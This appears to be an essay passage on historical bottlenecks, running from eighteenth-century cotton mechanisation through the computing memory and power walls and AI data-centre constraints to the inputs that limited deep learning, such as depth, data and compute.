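The inventions appeared in the right order, but writers drew the links between them later. O'Brien's draft survey, *The Mechanization of English Cotton Textile Production*, found that histories from the 1820s and 1830s supplied most of the material for this account. The explicit claim that the shuttle started a series of imbalances came from Thomas Ellison's 1886 book.

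This first step in the story has the weakest support. Weavers first used the flying shuttle for bays, a woollen cloth, and it was rare in cotton weaving before the middle of the eighteenth century. It helped most with wide cloth, and most cotton cloth was narrow. O'Brien puts the eventual gain in productivity at 30 per cent for broadcloth and 10 to 17 per cent for narrower and fancy cloths. With a gain of 10 to 17 per cent, a cotton weaver who had relied on four to eight spinners would have needed roughly half a spinner to one and a half more, rather than the four to eight more needed if output had doubled.

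Inventors do not seem to have turned to spinning after the shuttle appeared, either. The share of recorded textile inventions meant to save labour in preparing and spinning fibre fell from 46 per cent in 1720–33 to 23 per cent in 1734–53. These percentages must rest on very few cases, since *Theories of Technological Progress and the British Textile Industry*, by O'Brien, Griffiths and Hunt, counts only 34 textile patents between 1725 and 1749. A modest shift towards spinning is still possible, but the figures do not support a large one.

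People had also been trying to mechanise spinning before the shuttle could have caused any shortage. Kay developed a machine to spin and dress worsted, a woollen yarn, three years before he patented the shuttle. Lewis Paul patented a spinning machine in 1738, and Arkwright later drew on its design. Spinning was an attractive target even without the shuttle, because there were several spinners to every weaver.

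### Was yarn scarce?

If spinners were the binding constraint, their pay should have risen. In Robert Allen's figures, a spinner's daily earnings rose from 6 pence in 1700 to 8 in 1750 and 12 in the early 1770s, about when spinning machines arrived. Allen argued in *Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2009) that British wages were so high relative to the price of equipment that the jenny was profitable in Britain but not in France or India, so it was worth developing only in Britain.

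Humphries and Schneider checked this against the records of workhouses, charities and merchants in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*. Much of the earlier evidence came from pamphleteers arguing a case, and many historians had assumed that a woman could spin about a pound of fibre a day. In most places where Humphries and Schneider could measure output, spinners averaged between one and three and a half pounds a week. They found no substantial rise in wages before the jenny and the water frame. Allen replied that a hard-working young spinner could produce about a pound of coarse yarn a day, which Humphries and Schneider dispute in *Wages at the Wheel*. They also point out that he dropped the 12-penny figure from his calculations, which removed the peak that had coincided with the inventions.

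The new evidence undermines the wage explanation, but a shortage of yarn is still possible. Most of the evidence concerns wool and flax, with just 13 observations for cotton, all from one town in Wiltshire. In Lancashire, where the machines appeared, piece rates for spinning cotton seem to have risen by as much as half over the century to 1770. Low pay may also have hidden a shortage, because the spinners Humphries and Schneider describe were isolated women selling their work to powerful merchants. Thomas Griggs, an Essex clothier, usually paid a penny or two per pound less than his own standard rate. If each woman spun less than historians had assumed, each weaver also needed more spinners.

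The best evidence for a yarn shortage comes from the area around Blackburn and does not involve the flying shuttle. *Re-fashioning Industrial Revolution* (Styles, 2022) points out that the spinning inventions came when raw cotton prices were unprecedentedly high. Hargreaves was a weaver near Blackburn, where the main product was a half-cotton, half-linen cloth for printing. Makers of checks and stripes could save money by using more linen, but the Blackburn weavers could not, because linen took the dye badly and the print would have looked speckled. From about 1750, their employers also began giving them raw cotton and leaving them to get it spun. Meanwhile, the booming worsted trade was competing for the same women spinners.

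Hargreaves's jenny suited a weaver in this position. Its wooden clasp replaced the spinner's practised fingers, so his children could run eight spindles at once. The jenny relieved a real bottleneck, but rising demand, rival employers and a change in who had to find the spinners had caused it.

### Where the limit went next

The jenny sped up only the final spinning, so work piled up at the preparation stage before it, when the fibre was carded and made into rovings. In Lancashire in 1755, one woman doing this preparation kept three spinners supplied, and it accounted for 33 per cent of the cost of making yarn. In a French workshop with thirty-spindle jennies in 1779, it accounted for 43 per cent. A workshop in Barcelona in 1786 employed five people on preparation for every four at the jennies. If preparation cost as much as before, the two cost shares imply that the jenny cut the cost of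 final spinning by about a third but the cost of making yarn by less than a quarter. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different countries. Still, carding machines and large jennies for making rovings soon followed. This is a better-documented case of one improvement exposing the next limit than anything involving the shuttle.

The price of a pound of fine cotton thread fell from 38 shillings in 1786 to 9½ in 1800, according to *The Steam Revolution* (2021), an essay on the history of steam power. Some people had expected weaving to become the next bottleneck. In 1784 Cartwright, a clergyman, met some Manchester manufacturers at an inn in Matlock. One of them worried that the new machines would soon spin more yarn than English weavers could use, and that foreigners would weave the surplus. Cartwright proposed a mechanical loom, the others called the idea absurd, and he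 patented one the following April. The story comes from his daughter and may have become neater in the retelling. It is close to what Rosenberg described, except that the man who took up the problem was an outsider to the trade.

Cartwright's patent did not remove the limit. Power looms became a commercial success only after Richard Roberts improved them in 1822, 37 years later. In the meantime, manufacturers mostly hired more people. Economic Historian's *A Myth of Machines* reports that the number of cotton handloom weavers in Great Britain tripled between 1795 and 1833. This may partly explain the delay, since an industry that can recruit workers has less need of an invention. Manchester manufacturers asked Roberts for his next major machine, the self-acting mule of 1825, because their spinners were on strike.

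Larger mills also needed power. According to *The Steam Revolution*, nearly all the water-power sites around the main industrial towns were taken by the later eighteenth century, and lawsuits over water in the counties of York and Lancaster cost £10,000 a year. Scarce sites and unreliable rivers gave mill owners a reason to buy steam engines, so the cotton industry came to depend on the cylinders that Wilkinson had learned to bore.

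A shortage of raw cotton might have stopped the expansion. O'Brien and colleagues argue that from the 1760s the supply of cotton could grow more easily than that of flax, wool or silk, and that this encouraged inventors to concentrate on cotton. In the American South, removing seeds from short-fibred cotton by hand was the slow step until Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794. After that, planting and harvesting limited the crop, and planters expanded both by forcing more enslaved people to do the work.

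At the other end of the process, bleachers traditionally left cloth out in fields for weeks or months. Chlorine, which the French chemist Claude Berthollet introduced as a bleach in the 1780s, cut this to days. Much of what British finishers knew about bleaching, dyeing and printing came from France, Holland and the Near East, so the remedy could come from outside the industry with the shortage. O'Brien (2019), in *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry*, notes that the standard story often omits dyeing and printing, although finishing added considerable value to the cloth.

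### Imbalances that nobody solved

The records therefore point to several separate shortages in the cotton industry, which people met with machines, extra workers, imports or ideas from elsewhere. Later accounts linked the shuttle, jenny and loom into a single sequence. O'Brien objects more generally that explanations of this type fit almost any situation and never explain why one response took five years and another fifty.

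Rosenberg acknowledged that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and that even industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve. But he mostly started from successful inventions and looked back for the imbalance that had prompted them. A historian who works this way will find that imbalances lead to inventions, because the method leaves out imbalances that didn't. The sample probably also makes bottlenecks look shorter-lived than they were, because quick solutions make better stories than long failures.

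A fair test would list imbalances as they arose, then count how many led to an invention and how soon. Nobody has done this for the eighteenth century. The closest evidence is the patent record, in which O'Brien and colleagues found no sign that textile inventions clustered around one stage of production and then another. But few inventors took out patents for most of that period, and attempts that were abandoned before producing a finished design don't appear in the record.

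Rosenberg's own paper hints at when an imbalance goes unsolved. Farmers' problems were as obvious as any in a factory, but farmers, unlike mechanics, seldom had the training to solve them. Many had to wait for agricultural colleges and for new professions such as genetics and soil chemistry.

In other cases, no remedy was practical. Armourers spent the sixteenth century trying to keep up with firearms, and the armour they made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without the leg pieces. By the mid-seventeenth century, most infantrymen wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin.

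## What limited computers after processor speed stopped being the limit?

Some computer engineers published forecasts of the next limit before it arrived, and anyone can now compare those forecasts with what happened. Historians of cotton have a poorer record and must work back from an invention to the shortage that may have prompted it.

### Waiting for memory

A processor has to fetch data from memory before it can work on them. Main memory in most computers is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which is cheap and roomy but slow. Designers therefore add a cache, a small, fast store for data that the program is likely to need again. In the early 1990s processors were improving much more quickly than DRAM, and Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, asked when this would make faster processors useless. They started from the average time that one memory access takes:

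t_avg = p · t_c + (1 − p) · t_m

Here p is the probability that the data are already in the cache, t_c is the time to reach the cache and t_m is the time to reach main memory. They measured time in cycles, the ticks of the processor's clock, and assumed that reaching the cache always takes one cycle. As the clock speeds up, reaching main memory takes more and more cycles, even though memory is getting slightly faster too.

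The other assumptions in "Hitting the Memory Wall" were generous: the cache would handle 99 per cent of requests, and main memory was at first only four times slower than the cache. With processors improving by 80 per cent a year and DRAM by 7 per cent, the ratio between their speeds would grow by 68 per cent a year.

| Year | Cycles to reach main memory | Average cycles per access | Time the processor spends waiting |
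|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 1.03 | None |
| 2000 | 54 | 1.5 | None |
| 2005 | 726 | 8.25 | 39 per cent |
| 2010 | 9,780 | 98.8 | 95 per cent |

The last column depends on Wulf and McKee's assumption that one instruction in five needs data from memory, which gives the processor five cycles of work per access. In 2005 an average access would take 8.25 cycles, so the processor would be idle for 3.25 of them. By 2010, a processor twice as fast would finish the same program only half a per cent sooner. Wulf and McKee called this limit the **memory wall**. A bigger cache would not change this limit, because their model counted only the first request for each piece of data, before any cache could hold it.

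They added that they were probably wrong, since every earlier prediction that computers would stop improving had failed. By 2010 a trip to main memory in fact took a few hundred cycles. According to *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, a critique of the paper, the main error was to assume that a fixed share of memory requests would miss the cache. Caches fetch data in blocks, commonly of 64 bytes, so a program that reads a list of eight-byte numbers in order misses at most once every eight reads. Processors also began to prefetch, detecting such patterns and requesting the next block before the program needs it. Designers added more levels of cache as well, which *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) traces from Intel's 386 in 1986 to IBM's Power 8 in 2014.

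Prefetching hides latency, the delay before data arrive, but the same number of bytes still has to travel. It therefore helps only while memory has spare bandwidth, which is the capacity to deliver more bytes per second. Wulf and McKee assumed that memory had no spare bandwidth, and this assumption has held up better than the dates they predicted.

### The power wall

The other half of the forecast failed because processors stopped getting faster at anything like 80 per cent a year. The reason was heat.

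A switching transistor uses power roughly in proportion to C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same proportion. The left column below shows their result for a 30 per cent shrink, and the right column shows what happens if the voltage stays the same.

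| After a 30 per cent shrink | Voltage also falls 30 per cent | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.43 | × 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Transistors in the same area | × 2.04 | × 2.04 |
| Heat from the same area | × 1 | × 2.04 |

Under **Dennard scaling**, which lasted until about 2005, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors and a faster clock but ran no hotter. A transistor turns off when its voltage drops below a threshold, and engineers have to lower that threshold to keep the transistor fast at a lower supply voltage. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold is lowered. Once supply voltages had fallen to about one volt, lowering them further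 would have wasted more power in leakage than it saved in switching.

Chip makers then reached a limit on power, known as the **power wall**, and stopped raising clock speeds. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and Intel cancelled the 4-gigahertz version. The power wall also eased the memory wall, because the wait for memory, measured in clock cycles, nearly stopped growing once the cycles stopped getting shorter.

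Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used them to build several processors, or cores, side by side. If a core runs 20 per cent slower and therefore needs 20 per cent less voltage, it uses 0.8³ of the power, or about half. Two of these cores use about as much power as the original one and together do 1.6 times the work, if the work can be divided between them.

That proviso meant that programmers had to rewrite existing programs to use several cores, whereas earlier programs had run faster on each new processor without any changes. Even after rewriting, by Amdahl's law, a program that spends a tenth of its time on sequential work runs only 6.4 times as fast on 16 cores as on one. The cores also had to share one connection to memory. Thomas Sterling, a supercomputing researcher, worried that the memory wall would starve multicore chips of data. In *About Memory Bandwidth*,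 Shalf (2007), a fellow researcher in the field, agreed that the danger was real but not that it was new. The total arithmetic a chip could do was still doubling every 18 months, as before, so its need for data grew at the same rate regardless of the number of cores.

### Chips that cannot run all at once

Adding more cores got around the power limit only for a while. In MIRI's interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), the computer architect explained that if transistors shrink faster than their power use falls, a chip will eventually hold more of them than it can switch on at once. **Dark silicon** is the fraction that must stay off at any moment for lack of power.

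In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) predicted how much of a chip would have to stay powered off. They combined models of future transistors, single cores and whole multicore chips, and applied them to a set of parallel programs. They predicted that 21 per cent of a chip would already have to stay off at the next transistor size, and more than half by the last generation they considered. Over five generations, up to 2024, performance would rise 7.9-fold, compared with 32-fold if it doubled every generation. More cautious assumptions about transistors reduced the predicted gain to 3.7-fold.

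Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011), in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, replied that designers can keep every core on and run them all more slowly instead of leaving some dark. A core that spends much of its time waiting for memory loses little performance this way. This is a sensible objection to the idea of a half-dark chip, but the cores still have to slow down because power is limited.

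The more important response was to build circuits for specific kinds of calculation. A general-purpose core spends much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions, and a specialized circuit avoids most of that. If part of the chip has to be off anyway, the chip can hold several such circuits, each turned on only when it is needed. Phone chips have separate blocks for video, camera images and radio signals. Nvidia, which was known for graphics chips, added units that do little except multiply blocks of numbers, the main operation in neural networks.

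Specialised chips improved much faster than the 2011 forecast for general ones. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a roughly sevenfold rise in peak arithmetic speed from Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, to its B200, announced in 2024. But power was still a limit. The B200 uses up to 1,000 watts, 2.5 times the A100's 400, so arithmetic per watt rose only about threefold. Each B200 also consists of two very large chips joined in a single package. The forecast assumed a chip of fixed size and power, but buyers were willing to pay for the extra silicon, electricity and cooling.

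### When does memory bind, and when does arithmetic?

Whether such a chip is short of arithmetic or of memory bandwidth depends on the program. The **roofline model**, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, gives a quick way to tell:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

This works like the bicycle workshop, but with two steps instead of four. "Operations per byte" is the number of calculations the program does for each byte it reads from memory. On a graph, the attainable speed rises with this number until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat, like a roof.

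The B200 can do about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and read 8 trillion bytes a second from memory. A program therefore has to do about 280 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. The older A100 required only about 150, so a program that kept it fully busy may leave the B200's arithmetic units waiting for data.

Parameters are the numbers a language model learns in training. A model with 70 billion of them, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 billion bytes. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip reads all the parameters and does one multiplication and one addition with each. That is 140 billion operations, or one per byte read. The reading takes 17.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.06, so the user gets at most 57 tokens a second and the arithmetic units are idle 99.6 per cent of the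 time.

That wait is even longer than Wulf and McKee predicted for 2010. No on-chip cache comes close to holding 140 billion bytes, so the chip must read every parameter from memory again for the next token. Doubling the memory bandwidth would therefore double the speed, but a chip that could do twice as much arithmetic would not be noticeably faster.

A company that serves many users can do much better, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them:

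| Task | Operations per byte | Time to read | Time for arithmetic | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token for 1 user | 1 | 17.5 ms | 0.06 ms | Memory bandwidth |
| Next token for 64 users | 64 | 17.5 ms | 4 ms | Memory bandwidth |
| Next token for 281 users | 281 | 17.5 ms | 17.5 ms | Both |
| Reading one user's 2,000-token question | 2,000 | 17.5 ms | 124 ms | Arithmetic |

The last row differs from the first because all the words of a question are available from the start, so the chip can process them together. The limit therefore moves from arithmetic to memory within a single exchange, when the model finishes processing the question and starts generating the answer.

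The table leaves out the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every token. In a model with the same design as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token, or 3.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. A B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, and the parameters fill 140. The remaining 40 gigabytes can hold the caches for 12 such conversations, far fewer than 281. With long conversations, the chip therefore runs out of memory space well before it reaches the limit of its arithmetic.

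Engineers have found several ways around this. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two halves the reading time and frees 70 gigabytes for conversations, but may make the answers worse. Another method substitutes plentiful arithmetic for scarce bandwidth. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the parameters can yield several tokens. The work on wrong predictions is wasted, but little is lost because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

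### How fast the gaps are growing

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami et al., 2024) compares twenty years of growth in the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware with growth in the bandwidth of memory and of the interconnect (the links between chips).

| | Growth over 20 years | Average per year | A100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 60,000-fold | 73 per cent | 7-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 100-fold | 26 per cent | 4-fold |
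| Interconnect bandwidth | 30-fold | 19 per cent | 3-fold |

Over twenty years, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth has grown 600-fold, and the ratio of arithmetic speed to interconnect bandwidth has grown 2,000-fold. The gap between arithmetic and memory has widened more slowly recently. In the four years from the A100 to the B200, arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth fourfold, compared with the ninefold and two-and-a-half-fold increases expected from the twenty-year rates. Memory has kept up better because the makers of AI chips pay for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM chips placed right beside the processor and linked to it by thousands of short connections.

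Groq and Cerebras have tried to avoid HBM by keeping the model on the processor chip in SRAM, the fast memory used in caches. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Groq's chip reads its SRAM at roughly 80 trillion bytes a second, ten times the B200's rate, but holds only hundreds of megabytes. The 140-gigabyte model would need hundreds of these chips. Cerebras's chip, made from a whole silicon wafer, holds tens of gigabytes, which is still less than that model needs.

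Spreading a model over many chips makes it depend on the links between them, which have improved more slowly than anything else in the table. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a ten-year outlook, warns that delays, bandwidth and coordination between chips become the largest source of overhead as models are spread out. *Co-Fabric* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of interconnect, treats this as the memory wall on a larger scale, because a chip waiting for data from another machine is as idle as one waiting for its own memory.

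### Memory factories and power lines

By 2026 many of the limits lay outside the computer. That April, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, reported a shortage of HBM, the remedy for the memory wall. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the shortage had developed within six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. Advanced packaging, the process that mounts processors and memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, had also become scarce. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of IEA slides from June, includes both on a timeline of bottlenecks measured in years, along with gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines.

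The electrical items on that list result partly from how chip makers dealt with the power wall. If each chip uses more electricity and a company installs more chips, heat that was once a problem for the chip designer becomes a problem for the building and then for the grid. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027. By then, a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

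Better efficiency has not reduced AI's demand on the grid. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold every year. But people have moved on to video, long chains of reasoning and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Gustafson saw the same pattern in supercomputing, where users who got faster machines ran bigger problems on them.

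A new data centre must also wait for a grid connection. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects were waiting in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, though that figure includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries. The agency estimated that using existing lines better and making the rules more flexible could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term. A flexible connection might require a data centre to cut its consumption in the few hours a year when the grid is full. If the estimate is right, much of the queue comes from how operators run and ration the grid, and Goldratt's advice to exploit a constraint before paying to enlarge it applies to power lines too.

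Some American developers plan to burn natural gas on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. About a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building by the time of the April report. A data centre without a grid connection needs spare generators, so its developer must build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than it uses. It also needs turbines, and because orders for them rose by 70 per cent in 2025, developers may have to wait for those instead. The IEA doubted that on-site gas would be faster for the industry as a whole.

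Shortages in energy equipment and chip manufacturing seem to have limited data-centre construction more than money did in the spring of 2026. The largest technology companies had invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75 per cent more in 2026. If money had been the limit, so large an increase should have raised the agency's projection for data centres' electricity use in 2030. The projection instead stayed close to the one made a year earlier, at 950 terawatt-hours, about twice the 485 used in 2025, and the agency attributed this to the shortages. That is a forecaster's judgement and not yet an observed result. The agency also said that projects had grown too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so money could become the limit if investors lost confidence.

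The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The agency again warned of strained grids and disrupted equipment supplies, and called for urgent investment in grids (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). It counted 93 large "AI factories" with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak, according to 东方财富网 (*国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026), though developers will not build all of these centres.

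Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, concludes from the outlook that power grids, not AI chips, are the real bottleneck. That may be true for a company that has chips but no power for them, but it is less clear for the industry. Accelerators can go wherever there is power, so a lack of grid capacity in one region limits that region first, while a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many accelerators can be built worldwide. As long as memory is short, a faster grid connection in Virginia may mostly attract accelerators that would otherwise have gone to Texas. If memory production catches up after 2027, the same connection would increase the number of accelerators running worldwide.

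## Which input limited deep learning at each stage since 2006?

The chips in those data centres mostly train and run neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by adjustable weights (the parameters), adds the products and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. **Deep learning** is the training of networks with many layers. Since 2006, researchers have blamed slow progress on one missing input after another. Unlike the cotton manufacturers, they ran controlled experiments, so their diagnoses are easier to check.

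### Getting several layers to learn

Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, works backwards from the error at the last layer to find how much each weight contributed to it. At each layer, it multiplies the error signal by the slope of the units' response. With the S-shaped response that was standard in 2006, the slope is at most a quarter. Over ten layers, the signal can shrink to about a millionth of its original size (0.25¹⁰), so the lowest layers hardly learn.

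In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) got around this by training their network one layer at a time. Each layer first learned the patterns in the layer below without labels, and then the researchers adjusted the whole network together. Their network misread 1.25 per cent of a standard set of handwritten digits, against about 1.5 per cent for comparable networks trained in the ordinary way.

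That gain was modest, and a later experiment casts doubt on the diagnosis. In *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan and colleagues (2010) returned to plain backpropagation, running it on a graphics processor and training on a continual supply of distorted copies of the digits. They reached an error rate of 0.35 per cent, though the distorted copies make it hard to compare with the earlier rate. Layer-by-layer training was evidently unnecessary with enough processing power and data, and the good starting weights it provided had partly substituted for both.

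### Fast chips and labelled pictures

Graphics processors do thousands of simple sums at once, which suits neural networks. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained networks on them up to 70 times faster than on an ordinary dual-core processor. A network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks.

The same year, Deng and colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that people recruited online had sorted into categories. A yearly competition used 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses for each photograph, and its answer counted as wrong if none of them was the right category. The winners in 2010 and 2011, which did not use deep networks, had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 per cent. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton,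 reached 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up had 26.2.

ImageNet had been available for two competitions before AlexNet, so labelled pictures alone were not enough. Faster chips alone would not have been enough either, because AlexNet had 60 million weights and its designers reported that it overfitted badly (memorised its examples instead of learning what they had in common) unless they enlarged the data with shifted and mirrored copies. Processing mattered too, since training took five to six days on two graphics cards, and a network with half as many units in its main layers, small enough for one card, made more mistakes. This resembles the bicycle workshop with welding and painting both at 40, where doubling only one achieves nothing. Most of the design was old, since Yann LeCun had trained similar networks in the 1980s.

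### Depth

AlexNet had eight layers. By 2014 the best networks had about twenty, and adding more made them worse. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) rescaled the numbers passing between layers to keep them in a steady range. Their network matched an existing one's accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps, but very deep networks still did badly.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) compared networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, with and without shortcuts. All of the networks used normalisation. Each shortcut adds a block's input x to the output of its layers, F(x), so the block computes x + F(x) and has to learn only the change F(x).

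| Error on the single best guess | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without shortcuts | 27.9 per cent | 28.5 per cent |
| With shortcuts | 27.9 per cent | 25.0 per cent |

The shortcuts added no weights and almost no arithmetic, and the networks trained on the same pictures, so a lack of data or processing cannot explain the difference. Overfitting cannot explain it either, because the deeper network without shortcuts also did worse on its training pictures. With shortcuts, the team built a 152-layer network and won the 2015 competition with an error of 3.57 per cent.

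On a smaller collection of 50,000 pictures, a network with 1,202 layers learned its training examples almost perfectly but did worse on new pictures than one with 110 layers. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" attributes this to overfitting. Depth no longer limited performance on that task, but the number of training pictures did.

### Reading text in order

Until 2017, most of the best translation programs were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each word. They can't start on word 20 before finishing word 19. This work is the sequential share in Amdahl's law, so extra cores don't help much.

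*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which compares every word in a passage with every other. A passage of 1,000 words takes a million comparisons per layer, but the chip can do them all at once during training. The smaller of the paper's two main models scored 27.3 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, compared with 24.6 for Google's recurrent system, and took about a seventh as much arithmetic to train.

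The transformer needed less arithmetic than earlier models, so running in parallel can't explain all of its gain. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that recurrent networks predicted the early words of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, apparently because their running summary of the text lost information. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, redesigned the running summary so that a chip could train the network in parallel, and their model matched transformers of moderate size. Processing words one at a time was therefore a limit, but attention was not the only way to overcome it.

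Text had another advantage over photographs because nobody had to label it. A model can learn by predicting the next word, which the text already contains. Researchers call this training stage **pretraining**.

### Compute, money and a mistaken ratio

Researchers usually measure pretraining progress by the model's **loss**. At each position in the text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p over all positions. A model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 100 per cent chance would have a loss of zero.

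Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at the AI company OpenAI, found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the computing power used for training (training compute, C):

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The shape of the network hardly matters within wide limits. If these findings were right, anyone with enough money could buy a better model with a known design. OpenAI then built GPT-3, which had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters, and it was far more capable. Capital became a limit along with compute. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

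Scaling laws also help developers decide how to divide compute between model size and training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens requires C ≈ 6ND operations. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using most of any increase in compute for a bigger model. With ten times the compute, it recommended making the model 5.4 times larger and training it on only 1.9 times as much text.

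Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was wrong. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula in which a shortage of parameters and a shortage of text each add to the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants did not fit the original data well and estimated better ones (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366). With those constants one can work out what doubling each input would have been worth for DeepMind's two large models, Gopher and Chinchilla:

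| | Parameters | Tokens | Fall in loss from doubling parameters | Fall in loss from doubling tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Doubling a model's parameters takes the same extra compute as doubling its training text. For Gopher, doubling the text would have helped almost three times as much, so the industry had been increasing the wrong input. For Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as Gopher, the two gains were nearly equal. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.5 per cent of the questions in a broad set of exams, against 60 per cent for Gopher, and took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

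This comparison is among the best evidence in the history of deep learning for which input was scarce, because the total budget stayed the same. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 advice and traced its mistake to three details of the experiments. One was leaving out the compute used by a model's last layer, which matters a lot in small models and very little in large ones.

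### The expected shortage of text

Once model size and training text had to grow together, researchers began to worry about running out of text. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI warned that training might use up high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised this, estimating the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. They expected the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if companies trained small models on extra text to reduce running costs.

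A short calculation gives a result in the same range. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the stock. If training text and model size grow in proportion, each grows with the square root of compute, so using 20 times as much text takes 400 times as much compute. Frontier training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate a 400-fold increase takes about four years.

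Developers can stretch the supply of text by training a model on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but that the benefit of further repetition eventually vanished. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition.

Companies can also train models on text that other models write. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, trained each generation of a model on the previous one's output, and rare words and ideas gradually disappeared. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that this did not happen if the original human text stayed in the training data. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini and colleagues (2024) had a model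 paraphrase messy web pages, and pretraining on the paraphrases together with the original pages was about three times as fast as pretraining on the originals alone. All of these experiments were much smaller than a leading company's training run.

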